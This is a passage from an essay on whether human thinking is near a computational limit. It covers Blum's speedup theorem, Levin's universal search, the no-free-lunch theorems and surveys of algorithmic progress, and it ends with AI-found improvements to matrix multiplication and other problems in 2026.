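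Some defenders of the near-limit view explain these differences by harmful mutations. Everybody carries some, perhaps hundreds, and a few of them slightly impair the brain. The most able people may have fewer. If so, von Neumann would be an example of a human brain with almost nothing wrong with it, and having even fewer harmful mutations could not make anyone much more able. These defenders add that about 100 billion people have lived, and none of them seems to have been ten times as able as von Neumann.

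The genetic evidence doesn't fit this explanation very well. Harmful mutations have some effect, but most of the inherited variation in IQ seems to come from a large number of common variants, each with a tiny influence, as with height. If so, no one has ever had all the helpful variants. Bostrom estimated that if scientists knew the effect of every common variant, parents could add about 11.5 points to their child's IQ by picking the best of ten embryos. Doing so for ten generations would add less than 130 points, because the returns diminish, but he thought the average person born as a result might be at least as intelligent as anyone who has ever lived.

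The absence of anyone far beyond von Neumann is also weak evidence for a ceiling. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten billion people should be about 6.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 billion about 6.7. Ten times as many people would raise the record by only about five IQ points. So we should expect a few people near the top and nobody far above them, whether or not there is a ceiling.

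Even if the mutation explanation were correct, it would apply only to the human design. Other designs might do better, just as other animals can grow taller than the tallest person on record. A person with no harmful mutations would still have slow neurons and room for only four or five items in working memory.

### Room for a better algorithm

Yudkowsky's more direct case for better algorithms comes from psychology. Decades of research on errors in judgement have convinced him that people are "very far short of optimal design", although he admits that this is a general impression that no single study proves. One of his examples is the Wason selection task. In a typical version, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must choose which ones to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people choose wrongly.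 The puzzle takes only a few steps and requires little memory, so a faster or larger brain using the same method would presumably fail too.

Deep Rybka 3, a chess program from the late 2000s, was far stronger than Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations a second. A crude estimate puts the brain at 10¹⁶, more than three million times as many. That estimate could be badly wrong, and much of Kasparov's brain was busy with things other than chess. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a brain uses many more operations to play chess than the game requires.

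*How Smart Are Humans?* allows that the brain's algorithm may still be close to *Pareto-optimal* for most mental tasks, meaning that no change could improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. If so, machines would still have the advantages in speed and memory that Chollet conceded. But AI systems could not keep improving just by rewriting their own software, and people could slow them down by controlling their access to chips and data.

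Bostrom's last advantage may explain why the brain does so much better at some tasks than at others. Seeing takes an immense amount of computation, but it feels effortless because the brain has specialised machinery for it. Engineering, programming and business strategy are too recent for such machinery to have evolved, so people have to rely on slower general-purpose thinking. Similarly, most people do much better on the Wason task when the rule is about who is old enough to drink alcohol.

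## The view that there is no single limit

The human brain is very good at seeing but bad at dividing numbers, so it may be close to the limit of efficiency on the first task and a factor of a million away from it on the second. If so, it makes little sense to ask how near people are to a single limit of thinking. Some mathematical results seem to go further, because they concern tasks for which no algorithm is the best, or even close to the best.

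### Tasks with no best program

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some tasks have no fastest program. For any program that does one of these tasks, another does it far faster on all but a finite number of inputs. A third program is faster than the second by just as much, and so on without end.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, state the theorem in a general form. Choose any computable function r to fix the size of the improvement. Then there is a task such that, for every program p that performs it, some other program q also performs it, with

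r(T_q(n)) ≤ T_p(n)

for all but finitely many inputs n. Here T_p(n) is the number of steps that p takes on input n. If r(t) = t², a trillion steps shrink to a million at most. If r(t) = 2ᵗ, they shrink to about 40.

Sheffield (2023), in *asymptotes in asymptotics*, sketches a proof for the first of these cases. The proof starts with a list of all possible programs. The task is to answer yes or no when given a length n, and the right answers are chosen to make fast programs fail. At length n, program i is allowed 2^(2^(n−i)) steps. If any of the first n programs finish within their limits and have not already been made to fail, the right answer is the opposite of what the earliest of them in the list gives. A program that keeps finishing in time will eventually be the earliest one left, and then its answer will be wrong. So if program i is correct, it must exceed its limit on all sufficiently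 long inputs.

Each allowance is the square root of the one before, so the allowances fall very quickly along the list. At n = 10, the third program is allowed 2¹²⁸ steps (about 10³⁸), the fourth 2⁶⁴, and the fifth 2³² (about four billion).

Following the rule gives the right answers but takes about 2^(2^n) steps, mostly spent simulating the first few programs. The rule contradicts each program at most once, so nearly all of that work is wasted. A faster program can store a table for the first k programs, showing whether the rule ever contradicts each one and, if so, at what input length and what the right answer is there. It never has to simulate those programs, so it finishes in about 2^(2^(n−k)) steps. Since k can be as large as we like, there is always a faster program.

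However, no general method can fill in the table, because none can tell whether a given program will ever be tripped up. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, warns that newcomers to the proof tend to overlook this. For every program that does such a task, a much faster one exists, but Blum proved that no procedure can find it in every case.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft illustrate how strange these tasks are with two computers, one unimaginably fast and the other performing one operation every hundred years. For some tasks, every program on the fast machine is slower than some program on the slow one once the inputs are long enough. But those inputs may be far longer than any that anyone will ever use. The table also takes up room. A program can save most of that room by storing only how many of the first k programs the rule will ever trip up, but it then runs slowly on a stretch of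 inputs of unknown length. According to van Emde Boas, Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that no method can put a limit on both the size of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it is slow. A brain or computer has room only for programs up to some length, and there are finitely many of those, so the series of ever faster programs must end for any physical mind.

The task in the proof is also artificial, built only to contradict programs. Hartmanis and Hopcroft also show that many other tasks have programs that nobody can beat by more than a certain margin. Sorting by comparison is one such task. Blum's theorem therefore refutes the idea that every task has a best algorithm, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary reasoning involves tasks without one.

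A weaker kind of speed-up does occur in tasks that mathematicians care about. Presburger arithmetic covers adding whole numbers but not multiplying them, and programs can decide whether any statement in it is true. According to van Emde Boas, each of these programs needs enormous work for infinitely many statements that some other program settles easily. Adding the other program's trick to the first removes that weakness, but the combined program will have another. No program is close to the best on every statement, though one may be adequate for all the statements that people actually ask about.

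### Universal search

A best algorithm has been known for half a century for search tasks, a large class of useful tasks in which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. Finding the prime factors of a large number is one such task, since checking the factors takes little more than multiplying them together.

Leonid Levin found the method as a young mathematician in Moscow. *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, his two-page paper of 1973, states that for any search task, some algorithm takes the least possible time, up to a constant factor and an added amount comparable to the length of the input. His teacher Andrei Kolmogorov thought this kind of optimality too abstract and was more interested in the paper's other result, an early form of the theory of NP-hard problems. Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, that he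 published when he did because he was in trouble with the authorities and friends feared he would soon lose the chance to publish.

His algorithm runs every possible program at once and checks their outputs. Computational Complexity's *Universal Search* (2003) describes the simplest version, in which the first program on a list gets half the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If the fastest factoring program is third on the list, the search takes at most about eight times as long as that program would alone, plus the time for checking. Nobody needs to know which program it is, and the factor of eight stays the same however large the number to be factored, so the order of growth is the best possible. If factoring has a polynomial-time algorithm, then we already have one, although we can't prove that it is fast.

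The difficulty is the size of the constant. A better version of the search gives each program a share of the time that depends on its length, so that a program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the resulting bound as

2ˡ × (the program's running time + the time to check its answer).

A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters long, a line or two of code. The slowdown factor for such a program is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. If the program could find a number's factors in a microsecond, universal search might need 10²⁹⁵ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The slowdown factor is even larger if the programs are listed alphabetically. Sheffield (2023), in *the best algorithm ever*, describes it as "only very technically a constant" and puts it at about 2^(2^1000).

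Universal search doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because it needs a quick way to check whether an answer is right. In Blum's task the answer is just yes or no, and there is no quick way to check it.

The same reasoning applies to matrix multiplication, which combines two n × n tables of numbers into a third. According to one of the posts published with Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the problem might have no smallest exponent. There could be an O(n^2.1) method, an O(n^2.01) method, an O(n^2.001) method and so on without end. But a computer can check a proposed product in about n² steps, with a small chance of error, by multiplying both sides by a few random lists of zeros and ones. Universal search can use that check, so, as Sheffield explains, an optimal algorithm for matrix multiplication exists, at least if it may make random choices.

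Hutter found a way to replace the huge factor with a factor of 5. His method spends a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs for ones showing that a program solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another tenth working out which of those limits is lowest for the given input, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit. It avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring any program without a proof of correctness. The search for proofs takes the same time however long the input is, so it adds only a constant to the running time, but that constant roughly doubles with each extra bit in the proof. Hutter also showed that, among programs with such proofs, very long programs can't improve the order of growth, whereas in Blum's task the faster programs keep getting longer.

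"Optimal" is therefore a weak description when it refers only to order of growth. A mind could match the best possible order of growth on every search task and still be too slow to solve any of them.

Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove hard theorems that no ancestor needed, so they must have a fairly efficient general method of guessing built in. To make the question precise, he considers colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. He asks whether there is an algorithm for this that no other can beat by a factor of ten on any infinite set of networks, or whether every algorithm can be beaten by that much on some infinite set. If the first is true, search has a limit tight enough to matter in practice. His evidence about people is suggestive, but we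 remember the theorems that people managed to prove and can't count those beyond them.

### An optimal algorithm of unknown speed

Universal search is optimal because it contains every other program. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran achieved something similar for one ordinary problem, without the enormous constant factor, in *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm* (2002). A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns. The question is how many comparisons an algorithm needs to find it if it can learn about prices only by comparing two at a time.

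Nobody knows exactly how fast the minimum number of steps grows. With m possible cables, it is at least proportional to m, since an algorithm that ignored a cable might miss a cheap one. An earlier algorithm by Bernard Chazelle needs at most about m times a quantity that grows with the size of the network, but so slowly that it would not exceed 4 for any network that could fit in the universe. The true minimum is somewhere between these bounds, and Pettie and Ramachandran proved that their algorithm comes within a constant factor of it.

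Their method first breaks the network into tiny clusters of at most about log log log n towns, which is two or three towns if n is a billion. For clusters this small, a computer can check every possible sequence of comparisons and find the best one. The algorithm uses the best sequence on each cluster, merges each cluster into a single point, and handles the rest with methods that take time proportional to the number of cables. If someone discovered a better way to find spanning trees by comparison, the search through small cases would already have included it.

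With sorting, people knew the lower bound and could see that merge sort almost reached it. The spanning tree algorithm is at the limit, but nobody can say where the limit is. The same might be true of a mind, so not having a lower bound for thinking doesn't tell us whether people are close to one or far from it. We can't use the same kind of proof to show that they are close, because the proof for spanning trees depends on how the algorithm works inside, and we have no comparable account of the brain.

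### What one step is allowed to do

David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan had already found a spanning-tree algorithm in 1995 whose average running time is proportional to m. It avoids the uncertainty by making random choices, unlike Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm. A lower limit always depends on which operations an algorithm may use, and for sorting this can make a large difference.

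The n log n bound for sorting holds only for methods that compare items. *Radix sort* uses their digits instead. To sort a million numbers between 0 and 999,999, the algorithm first puts each number into one of 1,000 bins according to its last three digits and gathers up the bins in order. It then does the same with the first three digits, keeping numbers in the same bin in the order they arrived, and the list is sorted. This takes two million placements, while any comparison method needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. People do something similar when they sort exam papers into piles by initial.

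A comparison gives at most one bit of information, but choosing one of 1,000 bins can give almost ten. Two million placements can therefore supply nearly 20 million bits, just above the 18.5 million needed to determine the order. The lower limit on information still applies, but the lower limit on the number of steps has fallen because each step can supply more bits.

Radix sort slows down when the numbers are very long, since it needs more passes. Yijie Han and Mikkel Thorup showed in 2002 that a computer can sort whole numbers of any length that fits in one unit of its memory in about n√(log log n) steps on average. Han also found a method that makes no random choices and takes about n log log n steps. Such methods pack several small numbers into one unit, so a single instruction works on all of them. For a million items, log n is about 20, log log n is about 4.3, and the square root of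 that is about 2.1. The actual speeds also depend on constant factors, which differ between methods.

Matrix multiplication is another example. A post of 29 November 2026 on Computational Complexity reports a proof by OpenAI that any method built from the four operations of arithmetic needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. There is no such proof for methods that work directly on the bits of the numbers, and one of those methods might be faster.

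We therefore have to decide what counts as a step before we can ask how close a brain is to the lowest number of steps. A step could be the firing of one neuron, or everything the whole brain does in a hundredth of a second, and each choice gives a different limit. Levin warns of a related trick, in which an algorithm appears to get faster only because each of its steps has become larger. Measuring time or energy avoids this trick, but the limit then depends on the hardware as well as the algorithm.

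### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) remarks that a general solver that matched the best specialist on every task would seem to contradict a no-free-lunch theorem. People often cite these theorems as proof that no mind can be generally better than another. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known ones in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

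A player wants to find a 1 by opening as few of three closed boxes as possible. Each box contains either a 0 or a 1, so there are eight ways to fill them. Whatever order the player chooses, the first box contains a 1 in four of the eight cases. The player has found a 1 by the second box in six cases, and by the third in seven. Changing the plan after opening the first box doesn't help, because its contents give no clue about the others. Wolpert and Macready's theorem extends this result to any finite number of options and values. All search methods that never repeat a test do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options.

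This average gives the same weight to every assignment, and nearly all assignments have no pattern, unlike problems in the world. Suppose a walker wants the highest of 1,000 spots on a path that climbs steadily to one peak and then descends. By measuring heights at well-chosen spots and discarding the stretches where the peak can't be, the walker can find it with about 15 measurements. Trying spots at random would take about 500 on average just to land on it. Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed in 2001 that the theorem holds for a set of problems only if shuffling the options always turns one problem in the set into another. The set of paths with a single peak fails this test, because shuffling the heights along such a path usually creates more than one peak.

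The theorems also count only tests, such as opening a box, and not the thinking between them. They set no limit on the number of steps a mind needs to choose its next test, and they don't rule out one mind being better than another at every problem that actually arises. They do show that a method can beat blind search only by using some regularity in the problems, whether knowledge of that regularity came from evolution, experience or a programmer.

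Universal search is consistent with this. If the answer to a patternless problem is 20 bits long, the shortest program that solves it may do little more than print those 20 bits. Universal search then takes about a million (2²⁰) tries, which is no better than trying every possible answer. It is much faster only when a short program can find the answer, which means the problem has some structure.

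### Intelligence on one line

The mathematical results leave open whether the different things minds do can be added up into a single measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that they can't. They reject what they call the linear model, which ranks animals, people and machines on one scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of goals and environments, and a being can be good at one kind of goal in one kind of environment and hopeless at another.

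To turn all these abilities into a single score, someone would have to divide them into types and decide how much each type counts. Suppose one mind scores 90 for memory and 40 for reasoning, while another scores 40 and 90. If memory counts for 70% of the total, the first mind wins by 75 to 55. If it counts for 30%, the second wins by the same margin. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to choose between such weightings. Chollet's ratio of skill to prior knowledge and experience has the same problem, because he averages it over a range of tasks that someone has to choose.

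They also object to using people as the standard. People learn to speak easily but are poor at abstract logic, and they can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A list of tasks drawn up by people will contain many that people are good at. Vision takes a great deal of processing, and leaving it out would exclude much of what a brain does, but there is no obvious way to put it on the same scale as solving word puzzles.

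The strongest evidence for a single scale is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. One number can therefore summarise much of the difference between people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that IQ may track some wider set of abilities in people, but they point out that this would be a fact about one species. Human brains all follow much the same plan, so the correlation needn't hold for minds built in other ways. Language models, for example, already score above the human average on such tests but fail at tasks that most people find trivial.

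They are less convincing when they predict that people will probably keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures. A pocket calculator is built very differently from a brain, and no one has an advantage over it in long multiplication. One mind could do better than another at every task on any reasonable list, and it would then have the higher overall score however the tasks were weighted. So even if intelligence has no single scale, a machine could still surpass people at all of these tasks.

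### Comparing minds with limits one task at a time

Those who think people are near a limit, or far from one, can give up the single scale and keep most of their argument. They can choose a task, a resource and a set of permitted operations, then compare how much of the resource a person uses with the minimum needed. For sorting cards, they would count the comparisons a person makes and divide by the known minimum. The ratio might be 1.2 for one task and a million for another. "People are near the limit" then means most ratios are small for the tasks we care about, which is vaguer than a claim about intelligence as such but can still be true or false. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument allows this, since they object to combining abilities into one number, not to measuring them separately.

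It is harder to decide how broadly to define the task. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what minds can do, because its results mostly concern methods that work for every case of a problem. Someone who faces a single case can exploit its peculiarities, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem. The minimum number of steps for a single case is also almost meaningless, since some short program prints the answer.

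Levin's work offers a way around that last difficulty, because it lets us ask how hard it is to find a short proof of one particular theorem, and not only how hard it is to prove theorems in general. For each program that produces an answer, he adds the program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The smallest such total measures how hard the answer is to find. If the best program has 40 bits and runs for 2²⁰ steps, the total is 60, and universal search will find the answer in about 2⁶⁰ steps, which takes about 37 years at a billion steps a second.

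But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a mind already has concepts that make the same program ten bits shorter, its search takes about 13 days instead of 37 years. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports a similar gain from an experiment in which reusing earlier solutions made universal search 1,000 times faster. So the limit for even a single problem is different for a beginner and an expert, and a fair comparison has to include what each mind knew at the start.

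Some tasks are too loosely defined for anyone to state a limit on how efficiently they can be done. Hutter says his own theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems, and "run a company well" and "do good science" are both poorly specified. Parts of such work can have limits, such as the number of experiments needed to tell two theories apart, but nobody can state a limit for the whole task until someone has defined success.

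## Whether slower progress means the limit is near: a survey of 113 problems

Hartmann expected progress in AI algorithms to slow as it had in sorting, because little would be left to gain. We can test that reasoning on the standard problems of computer science. Each has a precise definition and a dated record of improvements, and many have a proven lower bound, so we can see how often progress slowed because the limit was near and how often for some other reason.

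### How much the algorithms improved

Sherry and Thompson took their problems from 57 textbooks in 11 fields, using one book per decade since the 1960s wherever a field had one. They kept the problems that the textbook authors thought worth discussing, which gave 113 families of algorithms, and traced each family's history through more than 1,137 research papers. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the order of growth in the worst case. They left out algorithms that give approximate answers, rely on many processors for speed, or need a quantum computer.

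Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a polynomial-time method had replaced an exponential one. The rest were in between, and the gain depended heavily on the size of the input.

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than computer chips |
|---|---|---|
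| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Larger inputs show larger gains because a lower order of growth saves more on them, as merge sort does on longer lists.

Yearly rates average occasional improvements over long periods without any, which makes progress look steadier than it was. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Suppose researchers had an n² method for some problem in 1960, found an n log n method in 1990, and have found nothing better since. For a million items, that one discovery averages out to an improvement of about 20% a year from 1960 to 2020.

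Chips got faster through a long series of refinements in manufacturing, whereas a lower order of growth usually takes a new idea about how to organise the work. The maximum subarray problem, for example, asks which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that adds up every run from scratch, which takes n³ steps for a list of n numbers. He then reduced this to n², and Michael Shamos reached n log n by splitting the list into halves. In 1982 Jay Kadane solved it in a single pass by resetting the running total to zero whenever it becomes negative. For a million numbers, the three improvements reduced the number of steps by factors of a million, 50,000 and 20. No lower order of growth is possible, because every algorithm has to read the whole list.

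The half with little improvement includes some families that improved in a useful way. Sherry and Thompson counted a change from one exponential running time to another as no gain, because neither method could finish on inputs of the size they considered. On small inputs, the difference can be huge. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes 2²ⁿ steps needs 38 million years for 40 items, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 18 minutes.

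### The slowdown since the 1970s

Researchers improved about a third of the algorithm families known at the time in the 1970s, but 7% in the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson suggested that the rate fell because some algorithms had already reached their limits, the easy discoveries had run out, or researchers had turned to approximate methods.

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed another cause on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Perhaps there are always plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but people need fast computers to explore them, so algorithms improve only as quickly as hardware does. He predicted that algorithms for single processors would improve more slowly once those processors stopped getting much faster, while parallel algorithms would keep up their pace. The dates don't fit this well. Single processors kept getting much faster until the mid-2000s, three decades after progress in algorithms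 for them had peaked. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) dates the peak for parallel algorithms to the 1980s, long before most computers had more than one processor.

Progress can also be slow because few people are trying. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the memory use of the same algorithms and found that in nearly 80% of families, no later algorithm used less memory than the first. Many of those first algorithms already needed little memory. But only 14% of the papers that introduced an algorithm had worked out its memory use, so the lack of progress doesn't prove there is a limit.

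To test whether the algorithms had reached their limits, Liu looked up the best lower bound for each of the 113 problems. For 64% of them, the bound matched the best algorithm up to a constant factor, and for another 15% the gap between the two grew more slowly than n. She concluded that the slowdown might be a sign of success, because many of the algorithms were already near their limits.

Her figures suggest that finished problems explain much of the slowdown, but that progress also slowed on problems that still had room for improvement. If 64% of families could not improve and the rest had improved as often as families did in the 1970s, about 12% of all families would have improved in the 2010s, but only 7% did. The 12% is probably too low, because some families had already reached their limits by the 1970s, so more than a third of the unfinished ones must have improved in that decade.

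### What the 64% consists of

According to Liu's breakdown, 50 of the 72 families that make up the 64% have polynomial-time algorithms and 22 take exponential time. The evidence for the two groups is very different.

Of the 50 polynomial families, 32 have algorithms that take time proportional to n. For most of these, the lower bound is the time needed to read the input, which no future discovery can change. That makes them a poor guide to thinking, where reading the question usually takes only a small part of the time. Another 12 families, including comparison sorting, have n log n algorithms, and 6 have n² algorithms.

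Liu counted most of the 22 exponential families as settled because they are NP-hard. This assumes that P ≠ NP, the unproved hypothesis that for some problems a computer can check an answer in polynomial time but cannot find one in polynomial time. Even if true, the hypothesis rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. An algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps could still exist, and for n = 100 that is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2ⁿ.

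The subset-sum problem, one of the 22, shows how much algorithms can improve within the exponential category. It asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Trying every selection takes about 2ⁿ steps, but a method from 1974 splits the list in half and needs only about 2^(n/2). For 60 numbers, that is a billion steps instead of a billion billion. Researchers found this method two years after learning that the problem was NP-hard.

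About 15% of all the lower bounds are conditional on either P ≠ NP or the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. People believe such hypotheses mainly because nobody has refuted them, so the hypotheses are themselves inferred from a lack of progress. In *Matching Triangles and Basing Hardness on an Extremely Popular Conjecture*, Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and Yu (2015) tried to use a safer assumption, that at least one of three popular hypotheses is true. They argued that all three could be false only if three separate research communities had each missed a breakthrough. The hypotheses on 3SUM and on shortest paths were refuted in 2026, which leaves only the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis.

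The 64% is probably too high as an estimate for algorithms in general, because the problems come from textbooks. Liu points out that textbook problems are likely to be unusually well studied. A problem may also get into a textbook because somebody found a neat, fast way to solve it.

Her bounds apply only to exact answers, and an approximate answer sometimes takes far less computation. An exact solution to one travelling salesman problem with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. Li and colleagues found that such methods greatly reduce the computation needed for about a fifth of 118 problems, a slightly extended version of the original list. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard ones can be approximated in polynomial time. For most problems,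 though, approximation has brought no noticeable gain.

Nobody has published a breakdown to replace Liu's. Algorithm Wiki's *Research* page still lists the planned sequel as a working paper. Rome and colleagues repeat the 64%, while Li and colleagues cite the same work for a figure of "around half".

### Entries that later work has overtaken

Maximum flow is the problem of finding the most traffic, water or data a network can carry from one point to another when every link has a fixed capacity. Liu's table gives it a conditional lower bound of n², taken from Abboud and colleagues. But their theorem is about the harder problem of finding the largest flow from one point to each of the others. They mention that algorithms could already solve the ordinary problem in about n^1.5 steps on networks with few links, so the entry was wrong from the start.

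Chen, Kyng and colleagues showed in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022) that the ordinary problem can be solved much faster still, in m^(1+o(1)) steps, where m is the number of links and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Their algorithm improves the flow about m times, each time around a single loop of links, and tracks the network so that it can find each loop without searching everything again. Any algorithm has to read all m links, so the exponent can hardly be lowered further.

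The same algorithm handles minimum-cost flow, in which every link also has a price. The history of that problem shows that a small gain doesn't mean the limit is near. On networks with few links, the best method of the 1980s took about m² steps, where m is the number of links. In 2008 the exponent fell from 2 to 1.5, the first progress in two decades. By 2021 it had fallen only to about 1.483, but a year later it was practically 1. For a million links, ignoring constant factors and other slowly growing ones, these improvements cut the number of steps by factors of 1,000, 1.3 and almost 800.

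Maximum matching went even longer without progress. The task is to form as many pairs as possible from a group when only some members are willing to work together. For groups with few willing pairs, the best method dated from 1980 and took about m√n steps, where n is the number of people and m the number of willing pairs. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that takes m^(1+o(1)) steps, which removes a factor of about a thousand for a million people. The day before, Li, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Maximum Cardinality Matching in $n^{2+o(1)}$ Time*, had found a simpler method that is about as good when most pairs are willing. Under Liu's definitions, a problem with a gap of √n is among the 15% that were close to their limits, so a problem in that group could still have room for a thousandfold improvement.

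*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists the matching algorithm along with faster methods for matrix multiplication, integer multiplication and subset sum, and a new algorithm for factorising polynomials. All five problems are in Liu's table. Five is a lot for one release, since only about eight of the 113 families (7%) improved in the whole of the 2010s. People had evidently stopped finding improvements to these problems while improvements were still possible.

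The lower bounds remained valid. For four of the five problems, Liu had found no general bound beyond the time needed to read the input. The fifth, subset sum, was one of the NP-hard problems she had counted as settled, and its exponent fell from 0.5n to 0.49n.

### Integer multiplication, where the gains did shrink

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so it takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Kolmogorov, Levin's teacher, conjectured that n² was the minimum, partly because people had used methods like this for thousands of years and he thought somebody would have found a faster one if it existed. He presented the conjecture at a Moscow seminar in 1960, and a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, disproved it within a week.

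Karatsuba's method saves one multiplication in four. To multiply 31 by 24 in the usual way, we need 3 × 2, 3 × 4, 1 × 2 and 1 × 4. Karatsuba calculates 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 4 = 4, then adds the digits of each number and multiplies the sums: (3 + 1) × (2 + 4) = 24. Subtracting the 6 and the 4 leaves 14, which equals 3 × 4 + 1 × 2. The answer is 600 + 140 + 4 = 744. For longer numbers, the method repeatedly splits each number in half and treats the halves like these digits. Doubling the length then triples the work instead of quadrupling it, so the work grows as the length to the power log₂ 3, or about 1.585.

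Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reached n log n log log n in 1971 with the fast Fourier transform, a technique from signal processing, and conjectured that n log n was the best possible. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n in 2019. Leaving out some intermediate methods, the series looks like this for numbers with a million digits:

| Method | Order of growth | Steps, ignoring constant factors | Gain over the row above |
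|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | n² | 1 trillion | |
| Karatsuba (1960) | n^1.585 | 3.2 billion | 310 |
| Schönhage and Strassen (1971) | n log n log log n | 86 million | 38 |
| Harvey and van der Hoeven (2019) | n log n | 20 million | 4.3 |

The last gain is only theoretical. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved their result for numbers too long for even one to fit in the universe, and they did not try to make the method practical.

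The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a multiplication method that goes below n log n, although few problems had given better grounds for thinking that progress was over. By 2019 the gains had been shrinking for almost sixty years, and the latest method had reached n log n, exactly where experts expected the limit to be. But no one had proved that this was the minimum. The only higher bound in Liu's table, n log n from 1969, is for "online" multiplication, in which the algorithm has to give each digit of the answer before it sees the next digits of the two numbers.

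The proven minimum time for ordinary multiplication is still just n, the time it takes to read the digits, and no known algorithm matches it. Even so, this bound shows that little is left to gain in order of growth. The 2019 algorithm takes time n log n, which for a million digits is only about 20 times n, so future methods can save at most a factor of about 20, apart from constant factors.

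## Two apparent limits that gave way in 2026: matrix multiplication and 3SUM

In the summer of 2026, progress seemed to have stopped on two famous problems, matrix multiplication and a number puzzle called 3SUM. The exponent for matrix multiplication had fallen by less than 0.005 since 1990, and the exponent for 3SUM had never fallen. In October, AI systems lowered both. Other researchers analyzed the new methods within weeks, so we can see fairly precisely what had held up progress.

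### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The textbook method for multiplying two matrices finds each entry of the product by taking a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplying the matching numbers, and adding the results. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and each needs n multiplications, so the method takes n³ multiplications in all, or eight for 2 × 2 matrices.

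In 1969 Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Suppose the first matrix has a and b in its top row and c and d below, and the second has e and f above g and h. The top right entry of the product is af + bh. Strassen calculated it as

a(f − h) + (a + b)h,

which is the same, because the two ah terms cancel. This still takes two multiplications, but each of the two results also goes into another entry of the answer. With seven well-chosen products, additions and subtractions supply all four entries.

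The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix splits into four 512 × 512 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven products of that size, each of which needs seven products half as large, and so on. After ten rounds it has made 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, where the textbook method makes 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion. Doubling n multiplies the work by seven, so the exponent is log₂ 7, or about 2.807, and the extra additions don't affect it.

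### Thirty-six years with one method

The exponent fell quickly for two decades and then almost stopped falling. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the records up to Zadeh's own. He reached it by refining a calculation that Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The table leaves out some of the smaller steps, and its last column ignores constant factors.

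| Date | Found by | Exponent | For n = 10,000, fewer steps than the row above by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | 5.9 (compared with n³) |
| 1979 | Bini and others | 2.7799 | 1.3 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 10.8 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 1.5 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | Alman and others | 2.371339 | 1.04 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 1.0015 |
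| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.371159 | 1.0002 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 3.05 |

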